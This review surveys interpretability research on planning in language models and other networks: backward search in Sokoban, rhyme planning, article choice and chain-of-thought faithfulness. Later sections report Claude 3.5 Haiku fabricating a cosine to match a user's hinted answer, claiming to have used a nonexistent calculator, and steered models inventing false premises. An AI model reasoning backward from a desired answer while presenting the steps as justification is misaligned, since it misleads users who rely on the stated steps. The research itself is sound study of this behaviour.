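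In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in simulator to try out moves. They trained probes to read from the network whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The readings often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target.

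To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations to represent the long route. When they did this for the player's route, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in about 30 percent of cases. For a box's route, the targeted changes succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of cases and the random ones in 4 to 32 percent.

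The interventions show that the network acts on its plans, but not how it makes them. The evidence for backward growth came from examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a similar network's weights, which are the same for every level.

The network contains groups of activations laid out like the game board, and each group represents movement in one direction. Some weights extend a route forward from a box, square by square, and others extend one backward from a target. For example, if a box is to enter the target moving right, it must first be on the square to the left, so the network marks that square for a push to the right. This resembles one step of goal regression, although a full planner would also require that the player can get behind the box.

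When a route runs into a wall, the same weights carry a negative signal back along it, which weakens the route and lets another take over. Erasing the stored values of the 59 sets of activations that represent routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing 37 other sets reduced it by 10.5 percent. The difference isn't just due to the number erased, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced the share by 41.3 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

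The Sokoban network therefore searches from both ends, and it learned to do so only from rewards for playing well. Its design probably helped, since it processes every square the same way and runs its layers several times before each move.

### What carries over to language models

These experiments show that training can produce backward search inside a network, even when the network writes its answer forward. It is much less clear how often this happens in large language models. Brinkmann and colleagues say their findings are specific to their own network. They also gave each node one token as a parent and another as a child, which ordinary text doesn't do.

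Small transformers trained on similar path-finding problems have learned different methods. Some work backward from the goal, some build sets of reachable nodes, and some just guess. These differences cast doubt on the universality hypothesis, which researchers often rely on when they generalise from small networks. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe it in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal mechanisms. A language model differs from all of these small transformers in size, data and task, so there is little reason to assume that it uses the same method as any one of them.

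Working backward is also the easiest method in a tree, because every node has a single parent. A writer who has chosen the last word of a sentence still has many ways to lead up to it. The tree results show that a network can find the easier direction when one exists, but not that networks generally tend to start from the goal.

A model that can search may not base its choices on a deep search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined the written reasoning of language models playing four-in-a-row. The models considered some long sequences of moves, but removing paragraphs from their reasoning showed that their choices depended mostly on the shallow parts. This evidence concerns written search in one game, so it doesn't rule out deeper search in the activations or in other tasks.

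Researchers have to look for backward planning directly in language models. They must be able to read a later word from a model's activations, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that the representation of that word must also cause the model to write words that lead up to it.

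## Do language models choose a rhyme before writing the line?

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for such planning. The first line of a couplet limits how the second can end, so researchers know roughly which word to look for and where the model will write it. A model could produce the same couplet in two ways. It could write the second line one word at a time and pick a rhyme only at the end, which researchers call improvisation, or it could choose the last word first and then write a line that leads up to it.

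In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model's features influenced each other and its output on one prompt.

### How an attribution graph works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the parts of the model that process information within each token position. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many represent something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyming sound. Replacing the original parts with the transcoder gives a replacement model.

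The replacement model doesn't exactly match the original, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms to make up the difference between their activations. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed.

After that, the influence of one feature on another comes down to a multiplication. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies a similar method to models that also process images, gives the formula:

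**influence = activation of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second**

If the first feature has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, the first feature adds 1.5 to the second. Researchers calculate these influences for the whole prompt, discard the small ones and group related features by hand.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The model also seems to use a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

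But the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach "Austin" by a route the original doesn't use. To check, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened and the features for naming a capital barely changed, which matched the graph. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers give the most weight to changes in what the model writes when they test the graph. Effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the researchers hold certain activations fixed during a test, so some of those effects are bound to match the graph.

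Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. This matters for verse, where a model has to look back at the first line to find the rhyme. The couplet is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish, and their method worked well on about a quarter of prompts.

### Two parts of one plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, defines two kinds of planning in language models, forward and backward. Both involve an internal representation of a word the model hasn't written yet. In forward planning, this representation causes the model to write the word later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

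Forward and backward planning are two parts of one process, although their names suggest a choice between two directions, like searching from the start or from the goal. Only backward planning is a kind of working backward, because it lets the intended word affect what comes before it.

Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and it would be planning forward if removing that representation stopped it from writing "Austin" later. But the model could predict "is" without representing Austin, so the sentence probably involves no backward planning.

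Even backward planning is a modest form of goal-first reasoning, because the model doesn't have to compare several ways of leading up to a word. It would be enough for the planned word to trigger a learned association between animals and comparisons such as "like a".

Predicting a later word from a model's activations doesn't establish either kind of planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, yet a probe could easily predict its future output. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons why activations might reveal a possible continuation. The model may have worked out where the continuation leads. It may only have stored facts about the situation that imply the continuation. Or the probe may have learned to infer the rest itself. More than one of these can be true.

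### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining only at the last word to produce "rabbit".

The graph led back to the newline, the token between the two lines. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both words were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, and they later contributed to features that made the model write "rabbit".

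Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in the original model, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They did this at each token position in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the newline. This is partly unsurprising, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there. But they could add "green" anywhere, and it made no difference at the other positions.

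The evidence so far is of forward planning, but the word "like" provides evidence of backward planning. In the graph for that word, the "rabbit" features at the newline activated features for comparisons, which favoured "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", with wording that suited the other candidate. The planned word had therefore influenced the middle of the line as well as the end.

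They also added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, it would normally have written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

Neither new ending rhymes with "light", the last word of the first line, so the added word overrode the rhyme. One of the printed successes ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself. In another, a poem about a chatbot, nothing in the line "who tried to be helpful and green" leads up to "green", so a line can end as intended without showing much backward planning.

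The 70 percent figure measures how the model responds to a word that researchers inserted, not how often it chooses a word in advance on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They don't know whether the transcoder missed the features in the other poems or the model hadn't planned a word.

#### The same couplet in a later model

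*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a different method to study the couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. The method trains one language model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original activations, the more information about them the description must contain.

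The description of the newline after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the newline. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common line endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

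The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The describing model also sometimes invents details, which is why the researchers needed the intervention. Still, the result extends the finding to another Claude model and doesn't depend on a transcoder. But the same company tested the same couplet again, so the result is weak evidence of how common such planning is.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

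The shortest plan anyone has tested is one word long. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun, and it needs "an" if the noun is going to be "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences like this. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but a model could do that by guessing the more common article. Only the model with 14 billion parameters also wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a".

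At the word "is", the larger models had active features for "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made it much better, while multiplying random features didn't help.

Alternatively, the "accountant" features might simply raise the probability of "an" directly, as one word can suggest another. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features but froze all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including some that favour "an" in general.

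Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for another test, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the next word is "1". Larger models chose correctly here too, while some smaller ones worked out the number but wrote "there are 1 dog".

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examines how a model chooses between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's representation of a word, whether the word begins with a vowel sound. The classifier was trained on words with regular spelling, but it also got nearly all exceptions such as "hour" and "university" right.

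They then invented words for three small models. Each version of an invented word had the same representation except for the part the classifier used. When asked for a translation from Chinese, the models preferred "a" if that part indicated a consonant and "an" if it indicated a vowel. The models had never seen these words, so they couldn't have memorised the right article. Kim and Lee also found that the models predicted the next word just before writing the article and used that word's sound to choose between "a" and "an".

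These models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, a size at which Qwen-3 failed. But Kim and Lee's prompts already contained the word to translate, while Hanna and Ameisen's models had to infer "accountant". Small models may be able to look one word ahead when the prompt specifies that word.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. They steered 23 models from one answer towards another, for example from "eye" to "heart". When the new answer began with a consonant, all 23 wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, before they had written the answer.

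A planned word can therefore affect the word before it, even in small models. A rhyme is a harder test because the planned word is often six or more words away.

### Where the rhyme comes from

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether the newline plays the same role in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at different positions. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline did clearly better than a probe at the next word. In ordinary prose, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the models gather information about the rhyme at the newline.

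To find out whether they use it, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They ran the model on the first, replaced its activations at one position with those from the second, and counted how often the finished line rhymed with "fear". With the activations replaced in every layer, they got these results:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the newline |
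|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages could change a good deal with other couplets. But the contrast at the newline is far too large to come from the choice of couplets.

The first column doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation. Replacing the activations at "fright" with those at "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and any model that rhymes would respond to that. The second column is more informative. In most models, the rhyme information at the newline has almost no effect on the ending, even though a probe can read it. These models apparently get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they produce the ending.

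In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the ending depends on the activations at the last word up to about layer 30, and after that mainly on those at the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Passing only those heads' information from the second prompt changed the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, compared with 63 percent for replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. Using random sets of heads instead had no effect.

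Maar and colleagues had found much the same pattern with another method. When they changed the activations at the last word of the first line, all 23 models responded. Only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly to a change at the newline.

#### A replication and its correction

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the rabbit experiment's position test on two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and at first the effect seemed to appear in them too. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for a model committing early to an answer that no later layer corrects. In one poem, adding a feature for "around" at one particular position raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46 percent, while adding it at any other position had no effect.

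This result resembles the one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the effect occurred at a different position. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme, and the effect was at the final token, where the model was about to write the rhyming word. A correction in July 2026 acknowledged this and added that the newline had no effect in these models. Pushing a model towards a word just as it chooses that word could also work if the model were improvising.

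In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then tested the newline more thoroughly on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all 247 cases with a clear effect, the effect occurred at the final token. Random features also had their greatest effect there, although it was much smaller. Any intervention evidently has the most effect at the final token, so an effect there is little evidence of when the model chose a rhyme.

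Jacopin also had the models write the whole line after changing a feature at the newline. In one set, the added word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme stayed the same. The feature affected the next word in these models, whereas a similar change at the same position in Claude 3.5 Haiku usually put the word at the end of the line.

These experiments could have missed a plan because Jacopin chose features by the words they make a model write, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished line. So Jacopin added a test that used no features, replacing all the activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, which is fair for models of this size.

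### Whether the ending shapes the line

Finding the rhyme at the newline would show only forward planning. To test for backward planning, researchers have to examine the words in the middle of the line.

Maar and colleagues used ten groups of rhyming words and wrote 105 first lines for each with the help of another model. They calculated the average activation at the end of the lines in each group and steered from one rhyme to another by adding:

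**1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)**

In one example, steering Gemma2 9B at a single token changed a line well before its last word. Without steering, the model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A line can change without setting up the new rhyme any better. To test for this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model finish what remained. For example, the fragment "And stood for years, enduring every" had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the model has no "brick" to rhyme with. If it still tends to write "trick" or another word with that sound, the fragment itself must make such a word likely.

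All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Under steering, models produced the new rhyme at close to the normal rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen reached almost the opposite conclusion about rhyme. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and had them write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent if lines with only matching vowels were counted. Its attribution graphs usually showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end, features indicating that the line was about to finish caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line.

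At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The middle of the line changed too. But when they removed the last word and kept steering towards the new rhyme, the models were just as likely to produce it after the original wording as after the new wording.

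Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set an even stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They accept a feature as evidence of planning only if it favours a later word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word.

Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test at any point in the line. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote that word, when cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

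The same small model did work backward from a later token in some programming tasks, though it improvised in another kind of text. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, written as "[1]" in Python. It wrote a comma to add a sorting rule, partly because of a feature for the "1" that would come eight tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

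### Why the studies disagree

The studies count different things as planning a rhyme:

| Study | Models | Required evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing a planned word at the newline changes the ending and earlier words | Found |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a planned word changes the next word, changes a word in between and removes the planned word | Not found |
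| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | The line leads to the rhyme even without the first line | Found in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | A steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does | Little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Replacing activations at the newline changes the rhyme | Found only in Gemma-3-27B |
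| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Changing the newline changes the rhyme | Not found |

The clearest conflict is between the results of Maar and colleagues and those of Hanna and Ameisen. Differences between the models can't fully explain it, because both studies included Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. This may produce the rhyme even after wording that doesn't suit it, which would hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the wording could lead the model to the rhyme, and even a small contribution would show.

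The positive result may also require less planning than it seems to. After "bathed in a golden", many models would write "light", whatever came earlier in the line. A model could pass the test by planning only the last three or four words of the line.

Both studies show signs of this. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry much of the rhyme information and matter mainly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in Qwen-3 that prepared short phrases, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night". When they used such features to steer models in simple stories, larger models were better at writing a whole phrase that suited the word. The two studies are therefore compatible if these models plan phrases but seldom whole lines.

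Researchers also differ in what they count as a plan. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku stood for particular words, whereas Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen, and Ma and Rui mostly changed the rhyming sound in their experiments. A model that stores the requirement to rhyme with "brick" may not have chosen a word that meets it.

Size explains some of the remaining disagreement. Jacopin puts Claude 3.5 Haiku at roughly a hundred to a thousand times the size of the four small models, and most measures of planning rise with size within a model family. But Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline and the smaller Gemma-3-27B does, so a model's design or training must matter too. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions.

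Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason training might matter. Ordinary training always supplies the correct earlier words, as it did with Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs, so failing to plan seldom hurts a model's performance. A model trained with rewards for its own complete answers has to continue from the words it has already chosen, which may encourage planning more. None of these studies tested this by training the same model both ways.

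### What a sceptic can still hold

A sceptic can accept all of these measurements and still think most language models improvise their rhymes. On this view, the model begins a sensible second line, retrieves the required sound as the end approaches, and prepares at most a short phrase. That fits the results for Qwen-3, Llama-3 and the small Gemma models. It could also fit those for Gemma-3-27B, because Ma and Rui measured only how the line ended, and the model may copy the sound to the newline early but choose the word late.

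Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the word "like". The sceptic could reply that rabbits go with carrots and hunger, so these features may have represented the poem's subject, and suppressing them would then change the wording even if the model had no plan. But this doesn't explain why the "habit" features were also active, or why "green", when added to unrelated poems, usually appeared at the end of the line rather than in the middle.

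The sceptic has better reason to doubt how often this happens. Adding a word to the activations shows that a model can write towards that word, but Ma and Rui note of their own experiment that a representation might affect the output only when researchers insert it. Suppressing a word the model chose without intervention gives better evidence, but the detailed results from this method come from a single couplet. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that experiment in full, because the model and its transcoder are private.

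A better test would swap the planned word for another with the same rhyme, such as "habit" for "rabbit", across hundreds of poems. The required sound would stay the same, so only the choice of word could affect the line. Researchers could then remove the first line and the last word, as Maar and colleagues did, and have an unaltered model finish the fragment. If it completed the lines written for "habit" with "habit" and those written for "rabbit" with "rabbit", a stored sound couldn't explain the difference. They would also need to cut the fragments at different points to see whether the word affected the whole line or only its last phrase. Gemma-3-27B would be a good first model to test, since its weights are public and it already relies on the newline.

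## Telling sound backward reasoning from steps made up to fit an answer

If a model picks "rabbit" first and then writes a line that leads up to it, this does the reader no harm, because nobody treats the line as evidence for its last word. Lindsey and colleagues also found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backward in a calculation, where readers do rely on the steps to justify the answer.

### A cosine that came from the answer

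Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for floor(5 × cos(23423)). The floor of a number is the largest whole number that isn't above it, so the floor of 3.8 is 3. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the answer out by hand and got 4 but wanted to be sure, and asked for brief step-by-step reasoning.

The reply correctly stated that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, that five times a cosine lies between −5 and 5, and that floor means rounding down. It then gave the cosine of 23423 as about 0.8, multiplied by 5 to get about 4, took the floor of 4, and told the user that this confirmed their calculation.

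The prompt doesn't include a unit, and the convention is radians. Subtracting 3,727 full turns of 2π from 23,423 leaves about 5.568 radians, which has a cosine of about 0.755. Five times that is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3. In degrees, subtracting 65 full turns leaves 23 degrees, which has a cosine of about 0.921, and the answer is 4. The user would therefore be right only in degrees, and the cosine isn't 0.8 in either unit.

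The floor changes from 3 to 4 at exactly 0.8, so a cosine of "approximately 0.8" could give either answer. The fact that 0.755 rounds to 0.8 therefore doesn't justify the reply.

The attribution graph shows that the 0.8 came from features for the user's 4 combining with features for dividing by 5. The "5" features drew on both the question and the model's earlier statement that it would multiply the cosine by 5. So the model found the number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5, and presented it as the cosine.

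Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", the model became less likely to write the 8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved it away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the cosine with √0.64 and again had the user suggest 4. The square root is exactly 0.8, so 4 is correct, and the reply looked almost the same. But this time the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64. When they changed the user's number, the model's replies sometimes included second-guessing but always ended at the right answer.

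They also asked about the cosine without suggesting an answer. The model answered −5 after writing that a calculator gave −0.8939. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method could have missed one. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They describe the reply that reached the user's suggested answer of 4 as motivated reasoning, which means choosing steps because they lead to a predetermined answer while presenting them as the reasons for it.

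The researchers acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graphs also don't show why the model used the hint. Few readers could repeat the analysis, because interpreting such a graph took a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic in 2025. Most readers have only the written steps and perhaps the chance to ask the model again, but four questions can help them judge those steps.

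### Is the target something to make or something claimed to be true?

When the goal is to get six quarts into a pail, it makes sense to choose steps for their result, because carrying them out produces the six quarts. The cosine of 23423 already has a value, so the steps someone chooses can only affect whether they find it.

Many tasks involve both. Suppose an engineer is designing a beam to carry ten tonnes. They can work backward from the load to the beam's thickness, because they choose the thickness. They could use the same equation to work backward to the strength of the steel, but if they record the result as the steel's actual strength, the beam may break. So it is better to ask this question about each number than about the whole task. In the train example, the traveller chooses the actions, but "at home, have money" is a claim about the world.

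Reasoning can start from a claim, as a backward proof starts from its theorem, provided the steps support the claim.

### Do the steps hold without the target?

This is the forward check used for proofs. A reader can find a gap in the cosine reply without knowing any cosines, because the reply goes from "approximately 4" to the floor of exactly 4 without justification. Finding the right answer takes a calculator, and the reader has to check the earlier steps as well as the last line. A user working in degrees would find that 4 was correct and might accept the 0.8 too.

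The surveyor who picks recent sales to match an agreed price passes a simple version of this check, because the sales do average out to that price. But when steps support a conclusion without proving it, the reader also needs to know what the writer left out. To check the valuation properly, the lender would need all the recent sales nearby, or a rule for choosing among them that the surveyor fixed before looking at the prices.

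### Would a different target have changed the reported facts?

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the answer the user suggested. If the model divides each suggested answer by 5, a hint of 3 gives a cosine of 0.6 and a hint of −2 gives −0.4, but a fixed number has only one cosine. Anyone who can use the model can run this test with one more prompt.

But some things should change with the target. A line written to end in "habit" should differ from one written to end in "rabbit", and a plan for getting to the station should differ from one for getting to the airport. A conditional statement should change too. If floor(5 × cos(23423)) is 4, the cosine must be at least 0.8 and less than 1. If it is 3, the cosine must be at least 0.6 and less than 0.8. Both statements are true whatever the cosine is.

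So the model could have used the user's answer soundly by giving the range that an answer of 4 requires for the cosine and stating that the cosine might fall outside it. The user could then have looked up the cosine, found 0.755 and seen the mistake. The division by 5 became misleading only when the model left out the condition that the answer was 4 and reported one value from the range as a fact.

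Mathematicians also choose different lemmas for different theorems, but this doesn't make their proofs suspicious, because the lemmas are still true and one valid proof is enough. The surveyor's choice of sales does matter, because the lender assumes they are typical.

Passing this test doesn't prove much on its own, because a model that made up −0.8939 and then repeated it whatever the user suggested would also pass.

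### Could the search have ended in failure?

In the train example, the search found no plan that left the traveller with both a ticket and the money. Because the method can fail, its success is evidence that the steps are sound. Similarly, Goedel-Architect often proves that one of its own lemmas is false, which it couldn't do if it only filled each gap with something plausible.

Dividing by 5 hardly ever rules out an answer. The floor of five times a cosine must be one of the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5, and dividing any of these by 5 gives a number from −1 to 1, which could be a cosine. The check would therefore "confirm" all 11 answers, ten of which are wrong. It would reject an answer of 7, since 1.4 can't be a cosine, but a more useful measure of a check is how many plausible wrong answers it would reject, and this one would reject none.

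The surveyor's search could also fail, but this is unlikely. If there were 12 recent sales nearby and the report needed three, the surveyor could choose them in 220 ways, and it would be surprising if none of these averaged close to the agreed price.

Some searches, however, never fail because a solution always exists. With a four-quart and a nine-quart pail, for example, you can measure any whole number of quarts from one to nine. A good search will always succeed on this problem, and that is no reason for suspicion, because anyone can check the answer by doing the pouring.

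### Why one question isn't enough

| Case | Target | Do the steps hold without it? | Do they change with it? | Could the search reject a wrong target? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six quarts from two pails | Made | Yes | Yes | Nothing from one to nine quarts is impossible | Yes |
| Couplet ending in "rabbit" | Made | The line makes no argument | Yes | Any suitable word will do | Yes |
| √0.64, user suggests 4 | Claimed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
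| "If the answer is 4, the cosine is at least 0.8 and less than 1" | Assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone looks up the cosine | Yes |
| Cosine, user suggests 4 | Claimed | No | Yes | Hardly ever | No |
| Cosine from an imaginary calculator | None suggested | No | No target to follow | No target to reject | No |
| Surveyor's chosen sales | Claimed | Yes, if you ignore how they were chosen | Yes | Hardly ever | No |

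No other column on its own matches the verdicts in the last column. For example, steps that change with the target are a bad sign in a calculation but fine in a poem.

If the target is something to make, it is usually enough to check that the steps produce it and that the starting facts are true. If the steps are meant to prove a claim, this forward check is enough. The other two questions matter most when the steps only support the claim, or when the reader can't check them. A lender who doesn't have the full list of sales can still ask the surveyor what price would have made them report a mismatch.

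### Answers that come before the reasoning

It would also help to know whether a model already has an answer when it starts its chain of thought. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning.

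They averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the averages. On 500 new questions for each task, they measured how closely the activations pointed in this direction. The score is the chance that a random "yes" question ranks above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the averages across the five models:

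| Task | How well early activations predict the answer | Gain in accuracy from writing a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models usually settle on an answer before reasoning, except in logical deduction, where they work it out as they write. The table broadly supports this, but the gain from a chain of thought doesn't closely track how predictable the answers were from early activations. A chain of thought helped about as much with sport as with logical deduction, yet the early activations predicted the sport answers much better. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its chain of thought and also had the most predictable answers.

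Another test replaced the chain of thought with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed its answer no more than 20 percent of the time. This suggests that the models seldom needed the written reasoning, though they may have worked out the answer at the last moment rather than by the colon. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer, although its early activations predicted that answer rather poorly.

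#### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues then used the difference between "yes" and "no" to steer the models. As a model wrote its reasoning and answer, they pushed its activations towards the wrong answer at every token. This changed answers more often than pushing equally hard in a random direction, especially in the larger models, which random pushes barely affected.

Some of the resulting reasoning contained false premises. In one example, the model correctly recognised that a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was implausible, but wrote that Messi was a basketball player after it was steered towards "yes". In another, it was given that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and inferred that Ada finished above Mel.

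Other reasoning was accurate but didn't support the answer. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind the wrong answers. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 cases as having only false premises, 40 as having only an unsupported conclusion and 108 as having both faults. It labeled the other five as having neither, which must be an error, since sound reasoning can't reach a wrong answer. When it classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time. Cases with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that strong steering also damages reasoning in general.

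The unsupported conclusions are weak evidence about early answers. Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote the answer, so the steering may just have made it write the wrong word. The false premises are more informative, because the model wrote them before the answer and they supported it. They show that pushing a model towards an answer can change the facts it reports. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens without steering.

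A reader could catch all three examples with the forward check, without seeing any activations. But someone who had never heard of Messi might well accept the false premise.

### Is an early answer a fault?

Having an answer early isn't necessarily a problem. A mathematician often believes a conjecture long before proving it, and a cardiologist may recognise a disease at once. One of the anachronism questions describes a soldier using an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and the error is obvious without a chain of thought.

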